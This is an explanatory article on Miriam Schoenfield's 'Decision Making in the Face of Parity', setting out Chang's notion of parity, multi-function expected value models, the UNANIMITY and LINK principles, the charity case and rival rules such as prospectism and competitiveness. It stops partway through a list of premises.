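# Miriam Schoenfield's "Decision Making in the Face of Parity" and choice between options that cannot be ranked

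## Parity, incomplete preferences and why expected value needs extending

*Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014) is a paper by Miriam Schoenfield in the journal *Philosophical Perspectives* on decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Schoenfield argues that if some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other, then every rule philosophers have endorsed for choosing among such outcomes is wrong, because each breaks a constraint she calls LINK.

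The idea that two outcomes can be related in this way comes mainly from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) proposed parity as a fourth relation, alongside better than, worse than and equally good. She rejected the assumption, which most people make, that any two comparable things must stand in one of the other three.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose someone tastes a cup of tea and a cup of coffee and finds neither better than the other. We can test whether the two are equally good by adding a little sugar to the tea, so that it tastes better than before. If the plain tea and the coffee were equally good, the sweetened tea would be better than the coffee. For many drinkers it isn't, and adding sugar to the coffee instead doesn't make the coffee better than the tea either. By contrast, four quarters are worth the same as a dollar bill, so adding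 a penny to either side makes that side worth more.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets the reasoning out in steps. Call the tea A, the sweetened tea A+ and the coffee B.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, either could stand in for the other in any comparison. Putting B in place of A in step 2 would make A+ better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.

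So none of the three familiar relations holds. The improvement must be real, so if a pinch of sugar is too little to taste, Chang advises adding more until the tea is definitely better than before, and then comparing it with the coffee again.

Schoenfield takes "better" as understood, with "worse" as its reverse, and uses it to define equality and parity. Two outcomes are equal in value when they are comparable, neither is better, and anything equal to one is also equal to the other. They are on a par when they are comparable, neither is better, and they are not equal. It follows that parity is not transitive. For example, sweetened tea is on a par with coffee, and coffee is on a par with plain tea, but sweetened tea is better than plain tea, so the two teas are not on a par.

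Chang describes parity as a difference in value that has some size but no direction, meaning that it favours neither thing. Lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud differ greatly in tastiness, and the difference favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. The sorbet and a slice of apple pie do differ, since they are delicious in quite unlike ways, but the difference favours neither.

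### Rival readings of the same cases

The test can't show that tea and coffee are comparable, because two things with no comparative relation at all would also pass it. Joseph Raz, who used the test in 1986, concluded that things which pass it are incomparable. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in the introduction to *Value Incommensurability*, describe Chang's answer, the "chaining argument". It starts with a novelist and a poet who are not equally good artists, though neither is better than the other. If we make the novelist slightly worse in one respect at each step, we eventually reach a dreadful novelist who is plainly worse than the poet, and so comparable with the poet. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so if we reverse the steps, the original novelist must be comparable with the poet too.

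The chaining argument looks a lot like the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough of them does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chain relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". He may well be right, but this seems to matter little for decision theory, because on either view a small improvement to one option doesn't settle which is better, and that is what makes the choice difficult. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, treat parity and incomparability as the same thing for their purposes. Schoenfield requires only that value comparisons between the two outcomes make sense.

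Parity is also easy to confuse with incomplete preferences. Parity is a relation between outcomes, whereas an agent has incomplete preferences when they neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. Bales and colleagues imagine someone who can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both, and who has no preference. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. Saving the father therefore comes with a small bonus, which the person would like to have but which doesn't settle the choice. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes attitudes like this as insensitive to "mild sweetening", a small improvement to one option.

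An agent may have gaps in their preferences because they take the options to be on a par, but gaps can also arise in other ways. Bales and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and a finite mind can hardly have ranked them all. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2022), describes such gaps as ambivalence and classes them with desires rather than beliefs about objective value. Schoenfield's argument concerns value, and she assumes that facts about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. She adds that readers who would rather talk about preferences can read "preferred" where she writes "better".

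But one of the drinks may be better even though the taster can't tell which. Chang replies that if the question is which drink tastes better to you right now, your own judgement more or less settles it. Nobody has that authority over larger choices, such as careers, but she says people can still be certain enough to act on the judgement that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, defends the ignorance view against this, arguing that people cannot always know which option is better because their powers of discrimination and reflection are limited. An advocate of that view could add that a drinker may notice the difference a spoonful of sugar makes when comparing two cups of tea but miss it when comparing tea with coffee. If so, the test measures the drinker's discernment and gives no evidence about the structure of value.

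The rival view with the most developed theory is vagueness, which John Broome has defended since the 1990s. On his view, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the coffee is better, just as it can be neither for the claim that an orange-red patch is red. Believers in parity make the stronger claim that the coffee is definitely not better, the tea is definitely not better, and the two are definitely not equal. Broome once had a quick argument that vagueness rules this out, based on a "collapsing principle": if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

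In his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, Broome concedes that an example from Luke Elson shows the collapsing principle is not true in every case. Elson prefers to holiday in a large country rather than one that isn't large, and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large, so the principle yields a contradiction. Broome still thinks it holds in many ordinary cases, but he now relies more on the claim that vagueness gives the best account of how people should choose in hard cases. Chang thinks vagueness makes hard choices too easy. She says that if it is indeterminate what you should do,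 you may always settle the matter arbitrarily, which is not what choosing a career is like.

Schoenfield assumes that parity exists rather than arguing for it. She acknowledges that some philosophers dispute it, and says that her problem would probably still arise if the cases involved vagueness instead. She does find it implausible that every value has an exact exchange rate with every other, so that a mediocre piece of art would be worth a precise number of days of pleasant weather.

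### Expected value and its need for numbers

To find the expected value of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Schoenfield illustrates the idea with a case from Frank Jackson. A child is very ill. Pill A will cure the child, probably with a mild headache. Of pills B and C, one will cure the child with no side effects and the other will kill him, and you have no idea which is which. Let a clean cure be worth 100, a cure with a headache 95 and death 0. Then, even if the headache is certain:

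- EV(pill A) = 1 × 95 = 95
- EV(pill B) = EV(pill C) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

You should clearly give pill A, although one of the other two would have cured the child without any headache. Philosophers call this kind of "should", which takes your ignorance into account, the subjective ought. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, think you subjectively ought always to maximise expected value.

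The calculation needs a number for every outcome, and parity makes that impossible. Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, gives a short proof in terms of preferences that also works for value. Suppose a single function v assigns tea the number r. Coffee is neither worse nor better than tea, so v(coffee) can be neither less nor greater than r. Since both are real numbers, they must be equal. Sweetened tea is better than tea, so v(sweetened tea) > r. Sweetened tea therefore gets a higher number than coffee, even though it is not better than coffee. The contradiction arises for any choice of r.

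The usual repair is to use several functions at once. Each is one admissible way of putting numbers on the outcomes, and the facts about value are whatever the whole set agrees on:

- A is better than B if and only if every function in the set gives A a higher value than B.
- A is worse than B if and only if every function gives A a lower value than B.
- A and B are equal in value if and only if every function gives them the same value.
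- A and B are on a par if and only if the functions disagree about how A and B compare.

Two functions are enough to represent the preferences between the drinks. v1 favours tea and v2 favours coffee by the same margin, and adding sugar to either drink raises its value by 1 on both functions.

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 6 |
| Tea with sugar | 11 | 7 |
| Coffee | 6 | 10 |
| Coffee with sugar | 7 | 11 |

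Tea beats coffee on v1 and loses on v2, so the two are on a par. Sweetened tea beats plain tea on both functions, so it is better. But sweetened tea is still on a par with coffee, because it wins 11 to 6 on v1 and loses 7 to 10 on v2. The model therefore reproduces the failure of transitivity. Coffee leads plain tea by 4 on v2, so an improvement that added more than 4 to the tea on both functions would make it better than coffee. By contrast, every function values the quarters and the dollar bills equally, so adding a penny to either option makes it better.

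One can also model parity by giving each outcome a vector (a list of scores) and deriving a set of functions from the vectors, or by giving each outcome an interval (a range of numbers). Intervals are simpler, but they lose information that the drinks example needs, since tea and coffee both have the interval 6 to 10. Joshua Gert proposed that one item is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Sweetened tea, at 7 to 11, would then be no better than plain tea.

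Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, proved that only one interval rule leaves room for parity, given some reasonable assumptions. Under that rule, two items are on a par only when one range lies strictly inside the other, so tea and coffee would be equally good. She rejected this rule too. Apple, orange and pineapple juice might all be on a par, while a blend of any two is better than each of its ingredients but no better than the third juice. No three nested ranges allow that for every pair. Schoenfield cites Chang's paper as a source of interval models without mentioning that Chang ends by rejecting them, but she uses sets of functions instead and says that none of her main points depends on this choice.

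### UNANIMITY and prospectism

With many value functions, a risky act has a separate expected value on each one. Theorists disagree about what an agent should do when the functions rank acts differently, but every rule that Schoenfield found endorsed in the literature implies a principle she calls VALUE-UNANIMITY: if only value matters, and A has a higher expected value than B on every value function in the set, the agent ought to choose A. Suppose an agent can choose between two gambles on the same coin toss. One yields sweetened tea on heads, the other yields plain tea on heads, and both yield nothing on tails. If getting nothing is worth 0, the sweetened gamble has an expected value of 5.5 against 5 for the plain one on v1, and 3.5 against 3 on v2. Both functions favour the sweetened gamble, so the agent ought to take it.

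Philosophers who study belief arrived at a parallel principle, CREDAL-UNANIMITY. Some of them think a rational person's credences, or degrees of confidence, can be imprecise, so that it takes a set of probability functions to represent them. Suppose someone's credences that a horse will win range from 0.3 to 0.6. A ticket worth 10 if the horse wins then has an expected value between 3 and 6. The person should choose the ticket over a sure 2, because its expected value is higher than 2 on every function in the set. CREDAL-UNANIMITY generalises this verdict. It doesn't settle the choice between the ticket and a sure 5, because the ticket's expected value is above 5 on some functions and below 5 on others.

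Schoenfield's general form of UNANIMITY applies to an agent with a set of credence functions and a set of value functions. If every pairing of a credence function with a value function gives A more expected value than B, and only value is at stake, then the agent ought to choose A. This is about as cautious as a rule for many functions could be, since it requires nothing when even one pairing fails to give A more expected value. With one function of each kind, it gives the same verdict as ordinary expected value theory. The model already counts one outcome as better than another exactly when every value function ranks it higher, and UNANIMITY extends this test to gambles. Giving up the rule would seem to mean choosing an act that has less expected value on every admissible pairing.

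Its best-known instance is prospectism, which Hare put forward in *Take the sugar*. Hare describes the problem as a fork in the road for decision theorists, offers a theory for each branch, and leans towards prospectism. I. J. Good and Paul Weirich defended close relatives of it before Hare did, and Doody reports that economists who work on incomplete preferences use hardly anything else.

Prospectism considers every coherent way of completing the agent's incomplete preferences, that is, every complete ranking that keeps the preferences the agent already has and fills in the gaps. An option is permissible if and only if it maximises expected utility on at least one of these completions, where utility is a number for how strongly the agent favours an outcome. Offered plain tea, sweetened tea or coffee, an agent may take the sweetened tea or the coffee, because each comes first on some completions.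 Plain tea is impermissible, because every completion ranks it below sweetened tea. The same reasoning commits prospectism to UNANIMITY in a choice between two gambles. If A has the higher expected utility on every completion, the agent must choose A, because B is not best on any of them.

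## Schoenfield's argument against unanimity, premise by premise

LINK concerns choices in which you already know how the results of your options compare. It covers two options at a time, in cases where only value matters, and it has two clauses:

1. If you are rationally certain that A will bring about more value than B, you must choose A.
2. If you are rationally certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, you need not choose A, and you need not choose B.

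Schoenfield also gives a version for expected value. Assume that your credences are rational, and let "V(A) > V(B)" mean that the outcome of choosing A would be better than the outcome of choosing B.

1. If your credence in V(A) > V(B) is 1, A has more expected value than B.
2. If your credences in V(A) > V(B) and in V(B) > V(A) are both 0, neither option has more expected value than the other.

This version follows from LINK if you should always maximise expected value when only value matters. Ordinary expected value theory satisfies clause 2 because it has a single value function, which must assign two outcomes the same number if neither is better. If neither option has a better outcome however the world turns out, the two options therefore have the same expected value.

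Schoenfield argues that UNANIMITY is false because LINK is true and the two are inconsistent. The inconsistency comes first here because it is a matter of arithmetic and nobody seems to dispute it.

### The charity case

You have a large sum of money to give away. You could pay for 50 extra meals a day for homeless people, or start an arts programme in a low-income school. You know the two outcomes are on a par, and no promise, personal tie or question of justice favours either. If you know where each charity has its office, you may give to whichever you like.

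Now suppose you are in a rural area and have to deliver the money in cash. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which, so your credence that the meals office is east is 0.5. You have no phone and must soon leave for the airport. You see a man with a heavy suitcase walking east on a hot day, probably to the train station, and you could give him a lift if you drove east. Hare introduced choices of this kind, called opaque sweetening, in which one of two gambles carries a small sure bonus and you don't know which of two outcomes on a par each gamble will yield.

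Suppose v1 assigns 10 to the meals and 6 to the arts programme, v2 assigns 6 to the meals and 10 to the arts programme, and the lift adds 1 under both.

| | Meals office is east | Arts office is east | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go east, on v1 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Go west, on v1 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Go east, on v2 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Go west, on v2 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Both functions give going east an expected value of 9 and going west an expected value of 8, so UNANIMITY requires you to go east. But if the meals office is east, v1 assigns 11 to going east and 6 to going west, while v2 assigns 7 to going east and 10 to going west, so the two outcomes are on a par. They are also on a par if the arts office is east. So you know before you set off that neither direction will lead to a better outcome than the other, and LINK allows you to go west.

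The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose a function gives the meals x and the arts programme y, and the lift adds r to the first and s to the second. Going east then has an expected value of 0.5(x + r) + 0.5(y + s), and going west has 0.5x + 0.5y. The difference is 0.5(r + s), which is positive on every function because the lift is an improvement. Schoenfield points out that, as long as value is all that matters, we can turn any choice between outcomes on a par into a case like this by hiding which option leads to which outcome and adding a little value to one option.

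Whether UNANIMITY requires you to go east depends on your credence, p, that the meals office is east. The expected value of going east exceeds that of going west by 8p − 3 on v1 and by 5 − 8p on v2. Both differences are positive only when p is between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range the functions disagree, so UNANIMITY doesn't require you to go east. LINK permits you to go west whatever your credence is.

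### What expected value is for

Schoenfield defends LINK by asking why anyone cares about expected value. Consequentialists want valuable outcomes, and they use expected value because they often don't know which act will produce the best one. If you know that A will turn out better than B, a theory that favours B or treats the two as equally choiceworthy is no help to you. This supports clause 1.

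For clause 2, she imagines a doctor who recommends spinach over kale, although everyone knows that neither will make you healthier than the other. The doctor's job is to help you be healthy, and this advice goes beyond it. Similarly, a decision theory goes beyond its purpose if it requires you to go east when you know that doing so won't lead to a better outcome. Schoenfield says such a theory has an "expected-value fetish". She thinks this argument from the purpose of decision theory should override our intuitions about particular cases.

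The doctor example is less convincing than it first looks. Readers naturally take "neither will make you healthier" to mean "they are equally healthy", in which case the doctor has no grounds for a recommendation. But suppose kale is better for the heart and spinach for the bones, the two are on a par overall, and they come in unlabelled boxes, one of which also contains a useful vitamin. It wouldn't be odd for a doctor to recommend the box with the vitamin.

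In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody objects that even traditional expected utility theory doesn't always satisfy LINK. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone. You know that taking both gets you a thousand dollars more, whatever she did. But evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box, recommends taking only the opaque one. It therefore violates clause 1, although it uses a single utility function. Doody thinks evidential decision theory is wrong, but he uses it to argue that LINK belongs to one conception of rational choice and doesn't follow from the purpose of decision theory as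 such. This is fair, though it probably won't worry anyone who already rejects evidential decision theory.

Wlodek Rabinowicz (2022), in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, challenges clause 2 more directly. He shows that two acts can stand in the same value relation in every possible state of the world without standing in that relation overall. Suppose you can bet on heads or on tails, and a winning bet pays a dollar. However the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so their outcomes are not equally good, even though the two bets are equally good before the toss.

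He also explains that, in cases like the charity case, a state-by-state comparison misses how much better one outcome is than another. On v1, the best outcome is the meals with the lift, followed by the meals alone, the arts programme with the lift and the arts programme alone. If the meals office is east, going east gets you the best of the four and going west the worst. If the arts office is east, going west gets you the second best and going east the third. The gap between first and fourth must be larger than the gap between second and third, whatever the numbers. Since the two states are equally likely, v1 favours going east, and the same reasoning works for v2.

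A defender of LINK could reply that the functions only model parity. If the meals are neither better nor worse than the arts programme, the gaps on v1 don't measure anything and shouldn't decide what we do. Rabinowicz can answer this because he takes each ranking to be a permissible set of preferences, so on his account everyone with permissible and complete preferences would prefer going east. Schoenfield doesn't have to accept that account of parity, so the disagreement about LINK is partly about what parity is.

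### Full information and the primacy of outcomes

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine what they call the argument from full information. According to this argument, you would not prefer going east if someone told you where the offices were, and since you already know this, you may lack that preference now. They consider two ways to support the step from what you would prefer to what you may prefer.

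One possible principle is that you may always defer to a fully informed version of yourself. But suppose one gamble gives you sweetened tea on heads and plain tea on tails, and another does the reverse. You can be certain that your informed self won't be indifferent between them, yet you should be indifferent now. Restricting deference to attitudes that settle what to choose doesn't work either. If you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, your informed self would certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but not betting may be the only rational choice before the toss. Jackson's pills have the same structure, since someone who knew which pill was the clean cure would never give pill A. So deference needs some limit, and Francis and Gustafsson argue that nobody has explained why it should still cover the absence of a preference.

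The other support, which Francis and Gustafsson find in Schoenfield, is the idea that rules for choosing under risk exist to serve our preferences about final outcomes. They accept this idea but think it is hard to make precise in a way that helps LINK. One attempt is to count a state in favour of a gamble when the gamble has the preferred outcome there, and to treat a state as neutral when neither outcome is preferred. In the charity case every state is then neutral, so you may choose either option. But consider three gambles over three equally likely states, for someone with the usual preferences about tea and coffee.

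| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Sweetened tea | Coffee | Tea |
| G2 | Tea | Sweetened tea | Coffee |
| G3 | Coffee | Tea | Sweetened tea |

G1 has a better outcome than G2 in state 1, and the other two states are neutral, so you should prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, you should prefer G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. Your preferences then form a cycle, which is irrational.

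LINK doesn't lead to this circle. Its permission to choose either option applies only when you are certain that neither outcome will be better, and in each of these pairs there is a one in three chance that one will be better. So a defender can accept LINK and reject the idea that parity makes a state neutral. But she must then explain in another way why parity in every state lets you choose either option.

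Francis and Gustafsson propose a different reading of the claim that outcomes come first. On their view, anything that counts in favour of a gamble must come from considerations that favour its outcomes, such as pay or fulfilment. Suppose you could become a lawyer or a poet. The law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, and you have no overall preference. You face these two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
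|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | Lawyer | Poet |
| With the bonus | Poet, plus $1 | Lawyer, plus $1 |

Fulfilment favours the gamble without the bonus on tails and the gamble with the bonus on heads, by the same amount, so it favours neither gamble overall. Pay favours the gamble with the bonus. If lawyers earn $100,000 and poets earn $40,000, the gamble without the bonus pays $59,999 more on heads, while the gamble with the bonus pays $60,001 more on tails. Pay and fulfilment are all you care about here, and together they favour taking the bonus. Francis and Gustafsson say that principles like LINK show an "overall-ranking fetish", because they make you care about whether one outcome is preferred overall, in addition to the features that make it preferred.

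A defender of LINK could answer that her opponents add things up in the wrong order. They total each consideration across heads and tails before weighing pay against fulfilment. But you will have only one career, and if the coin lands heads, the fulfilment you would have had on tails is no use to you. If we weigh pay against fulfilment within each outcome first, we get no verdict on heads and no verdict on tails, so there is nothing left to add up. This reply seems free of any obvious mistake, but it means that LINK needs a defence of weighing within each outcome first, and the purpose of decision theory doesn't provide one.

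Her answer is also harder to accept when the stakes rise. Francis and Gustafsson describe a job that offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. You could instead take a fair gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so it is worse on both counts. But you might find the sure package on a par with each of the other two, and then LINK permits you to gamble. You can't end up with a package worse than the one you turned down, but you give up an average of $10,000 and five days of holiday, rather than a dollar.

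I think the charge of fetishism against UNANIMITY fails, because someone can drive east for the traveller's sake without caring about averages. This removes much of the support that Schoenfield offers for clause 2, though it doesn't show that LINK is false.

### Hare's most-reason argument

Hare has an argument for taking the bonus. If all your reasons for doing B are also reasons for doing A, and you have a further reason for doing A that isn't a reason for doing B, then you have most reason to do A. Only reasons you are aware of count. You might go west because you would help either the meals programme or the arts programme, but that is equally a reason to go east. The traveller gives you a further reason to go east. If you knew where the offices were, the argument wouldn't apply, because you could cite the arts programme, for example, as a reason to go west that isn't a reason to go east.

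Schoenfield replies that it depends on how we individuate reasons. Perhaps your reason for going west is that you could help whichever programme is there, and that is not a reason to go east. Doody suggests a test that makes this reply look weak, in which someone asks you afterwards why you chose as you did. If you went east, you can mention the traveller, but if you went west, you can only mention the location of a charity you couldn't identify, and you don't care about locations.

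She also doubts the principle itself. Jonathan Dancy has described cases in which a new reason for an act weakens the reasons you already had for it, so adding a reason needn't leave you with most reason to act. His cases show that the principle has exceptions, but giving a man a lift doesn't seem to weaken the case for funding meals or art. Her more relevant point is that when options are on a par, small improvements characteristically fail to settle the choice, so we should expect extra reasons to have odd effects too.

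Many people still feel that you ought to go east. Schoenfield notes that intuitions differ, and suggests that going west might show bad character, or that going east might have more moral worth, even if both are permissible. She adds that taking the bonus is usually right, because we can seldom rule out that one outcome is better or that the two are exactly equal. The intuition that you ought to go east may come from those cases.

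Bales and colleagues offer a counterexample, Two Charitable Boxes, to Hare's way of counting reasons. Your house has burnt down with everything in it. A charity offers you a voucher for either shop A, which sells suits, or shop B, which sells casual clothes, and you have no preference between them. The charity tosses a coin to decide which voucher goes in the left-hand box and which goes in the right-hand box. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box, and if the coin lands heads, it also adds a suit to each box.

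| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Voucher A, suit and dollar | Voucher B and dollar |
| Left box | Voucher B and suit | Voucher A |

You strongly prefer a suit together with voucher B, the one for casual clothes, to anything that includes voucher A. So you should take the left box, which gives you a 50% chance of getting both. But if we list your reasons separately, each box offers a chance of voucher A, a chance of voucher B and a chance of a suit, and only the right box offers a dollar. Hare's principle then wrongly implies that you should take the right box.

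Bales and colleagues conclude that we should count whole outcomes, rather than their parts, as reasons. They seem right about this case, where the value of the suit depends on which voucher comes with it. The lift is different, since it is an improvement whichever charity you fund. Hare could therefore restate his argument in terms of whole outcomes by saying that, for each outcome you might get by going west, going east gives you the same chance of a better version of it. The example doesn't refute UNANIMITY either, because UNANIMITY requires you to take the left box if every function gives enough extra value to having the suit with voucher B.

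### Indeterminate values and imprecise credences

Schoenfield thinks giving up parity may not help. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the meals are better than the arts programme, as defenders of vagueness would say. UNANIMITY still implies that it is determinately true that you ought to go east, even though you are certain that neither outcome is determinately better. She asks how that could be so if value is all you care about.

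Defenders of vagueness have a fairly good answer. On one common view of indeterminacy, each function is a complete ranking that might serve as the correct one, and a claim is determinately true if it holds on all of them. Going east leads to the better outcome on v1 if the meals office is east, and on v2 if the arts office is east. So you aren't certain on any function that neither outcome is better, and LINK as she states it doesn't apply. She needs a new principle, on which certainty that neither outcome is *determinately* better means that neither choice is determinately required. Defenders of vagueness can reject this principle, because going east has more expected value on every candidate ranking.

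The closest thing to a published reply is Tarsney, Lederman and Spears's *Share the Sugar* (2024). They discuss Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. They think people who believe in incomparable outcomes should probably reject this principle, and that rejecting it is especially natural for those who understand incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. They add that rejecting it would rule out Schoenfield's position, since her state-by-state reasoning implies the principle.

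Schoenfield's other extension concerns imprecise credences. People usually adopt these, as Elga explains in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, because some evidence seems too unspecific to justify an exact degree of belief. Schoenfield argues that every rule proposed for such credences implies CREDAL-UNANIMITY, which becomes UNANIMITY once we allow several value functions. Theorists of imprecise credence therefore also need a new approach. For example, suppose a hazy memory leaves you with credences from 0.4 to 0.6 that the meals office is east. Going east then has the higher expected value, by at least 0.2, on every pairing of a credence function with v1 or v2, so UNANIMITY requires it, while LINK still permits you to go west.

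Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to this extension, but it is narrower than it sounds, because imprecise credences can't produce the conflict without multiple value functions. With a single value function, if you are certain that neither outcome is better, the outcomes have equal value in every state you consider possible, so every credence function gives the two options the same expected value. Someone who thinks credences can be imprecise but values are exact can therefore accept both LINK and CREDAL-UNANIMITY.

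## Rival rules for risky choices between outcomes on a par

If UNANIMITY is false, we need another rule, and Schoenfield doesn't propose one. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody shows that any replacement requires giving up at least one attractive principle. He uses a version of Hare's puzzle in which a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. You have no preference between the holidays, and an extra $20 with either one wouldn't change that.

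| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with $20 | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Larger box without the money | Skiing | Beach |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

Doody's four principles are:

1. Neutrality: if two options give you the same chance of every outcome, you must be indifferent between them.
2. Strict Dominance: if you prefer one option's outcome in every state of the world, you must prefer that option.
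3. Sensitivity to Sweetening: when two options leave you indifferent, anything you prefer to one of them you must also prefer to the other.
4. Never Worse: if an option's outcome is not worse than the alternative's in any state, you are not required to prefer the alternative.

Without the money, each box gives you an even chance of either holiday, so Neutrality requires you to be indifferent between them. Strict Dominance requires you to prefer the larger box with the $20 to the same box without it. By Sensitivity to Sweetening, you must then prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box. But however the coin landed, the prize in the regular box isn't worse than what's in the larger box, so Never Worse implies that you needn't have this preference.

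Hardly anyone rejects Strict Dominance, and Doody treats Sensitivity to Sweetening as part of what indifference means. So the dispute is mostly between Neutrality and Never Worse, which rest on different views of why states matter. If only outcomes and their chances matter, swapping the holidays between heads and tails changes nothing. But the swap can matter if you also care how the outcome you get compares with the one you passed up, because it changes which outcomes are compared.

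### Rules that keep Never Worse

Bales and colleagues call an option competitive if its outcome is no worse than any alternative's, however the world turns out. According to their principle, Competitiveness, you may always choose a competitive option. The principle is a constraint on decision rules rather than a complete rule, since in many risky choices no option is competitive.

Competitiveness covers more cases than LINK's second clause. Suppose you can have sweetened tea for certain, or toss a coin for plain tea on heads and coffee on tails. The sweetened tea is better than the plain tea and on a par with the coffee. LINK doesn't apply, because you are neither certain that the sweetened tea is better than what the toss would give you nor certain that it isn't. Competitiveness permits you to take the sweetened tea.

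Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle, Strong Competitiveness, plausible. It says that if some options are competitive and others aren't, you must choose a competitive one, so here you would have to take the sweetened tea. This can't be right in general, because it would require you to choose G1 over G2, G2 over G3 and G3 over G1 among Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles. Doody also objects that the principle would let a minuscule chance of a minuscule improvement decide between options that are almost certainly on a par. Competitiveness avoids both problems because it permits these choices without requiring them.

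A similar mistake occurs in ethics. According to the Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse", which makes the principle stronger. Hedden (2024), in *Parity and Pareto*, argues that this stronger version is false because it makes betterness cyclic when things can be on a par. The gambles provide an example if their three states stand for three people. Hedden adds that influential arguments about choice under parity and uncertainty are unsound because they rely on the stronger version. That is a good objection to Strong Competitiveness, but Schoenfield's argument requires only a weaker principle.

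The most fully worked-out rule on this side is deferentialism, which Hare describes but doesn't adopt. Unlike prospectism, it lets you use a different utility function in each state, as long as the functions share a common scale. You may choose an option if, on some assignment of functions to states, no alternative has higher expected utility. In the charity case, you could use v2 if the meals office is east and v1 if the arts office is east. Going west then has a utility of 10 in both states and going east has a utility of 7, so you may go west.

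Deferentialism is far too permissive. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and can't always rank a gain in one against a loss in the other. She can take a bet that wins her 100 matchsticks if a coin lands heads and loses her one if it lands tails. Deferentialism lets her evaluate heads with a function that gives each matchstick a weight of 0.001, and tails with one that gives each a weight of 0.999. Winning 100 matchsticks then counts for 0.1 and losing one counts for 0.999, so she is permitted to refuse the bet, even though it involves only matchsticks and she has no trouble ranking those.

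LINK doesn't have this consequence, because Mira would be better off on heads and worse off on tails. But Lederman's second case does cause trouble for it. Assume Mira values each extra item as much as the last and neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick bet | Lose 4 matchsticks | Win 4 matchsticks |
| Marble bet | Lose 2 marbles | Win 4 marbles |

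The matchstick bet gains her nothing on average, so she should be indifferent between taking it and not betting. The marble bet gains her one marble on average, so she should prefer it to not betting. It seems to follow that she should prefer the marble bet to the matchstick bet. But LINK permits her to take the matchstick bet if she can't rank losing four matchsticks against losing two marbles and can't rank winning four matchsticks against winning four marbles. This is harder to accept than Schoenfield's verdict about the charities, because each bet involves only one kind of item and so is easy to evaluate by itself.

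### Rules that keep Neutrality

Hare supports prospectism with an analogy. Suppose there is only one box, a coin toss determined which of two prizes it holds, and you may take the box with or without an extra dollar. You should obviously take the dollar. If there were instead two boxes, one with a dollar added, your options would give you the same chances of the same outcomes. So if those chances settle what you may do, you must take the box with the dollar in the two-box case too.

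Bales and colleagues reply that the one-box case is obvious for a different reason: taking the dollar gets you something better whichever prize is in the box. You should still take the dollar if a die roll determines the prize and makes one five times as likely as the other. But when a die roll determines which prize goes in which of two boxes, the boxes no longer offer the same chances of each prize, and prospectism permits you to take either.

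In the charity case, prospectism could require going east even if the chances were somewhat uneven, but that depended on the numbers. Let q be your credence that the meals office is west, and suppose a utility function values the meals d more than the arts programme and the lift at 1. The expected utility of going east then exceeds that of going west by 1 − (2q − 1)d. If q is 0.51, this is negative for any d above 50. So if your preferences put no limit on d, prospectism permits either direction at the slightest imbalance. This isn't absurd, since as q approaches 1 you are close to choosing between known outcomes on a par, and a small bonus shouldn't settle that choice. But it means that the appeal of a sure bonus can't be what justifies prospectism.

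Stochastic dominance is a more modest principle that supports the same choice when the chances are even. Both boxes give you a 50% chance of something at least as good as skiing, but only the larger one gives you any chance of something at least as good as skiing with $20. The same holds for the beach. Ralf Bader argues for taking the larger box on these grounds, and Rabinowicz defends a closely related principle; neither needs to appeal to expected value.

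Francis and Gustafsson give an argument for this verdict that doesn't start from stochastic dominance. Call someone coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if they don't mind whether they get X on heads and Y on tails or the other way round. The argument has three premises:

1. Transitivity: if you like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, you like X at least as much as Z.
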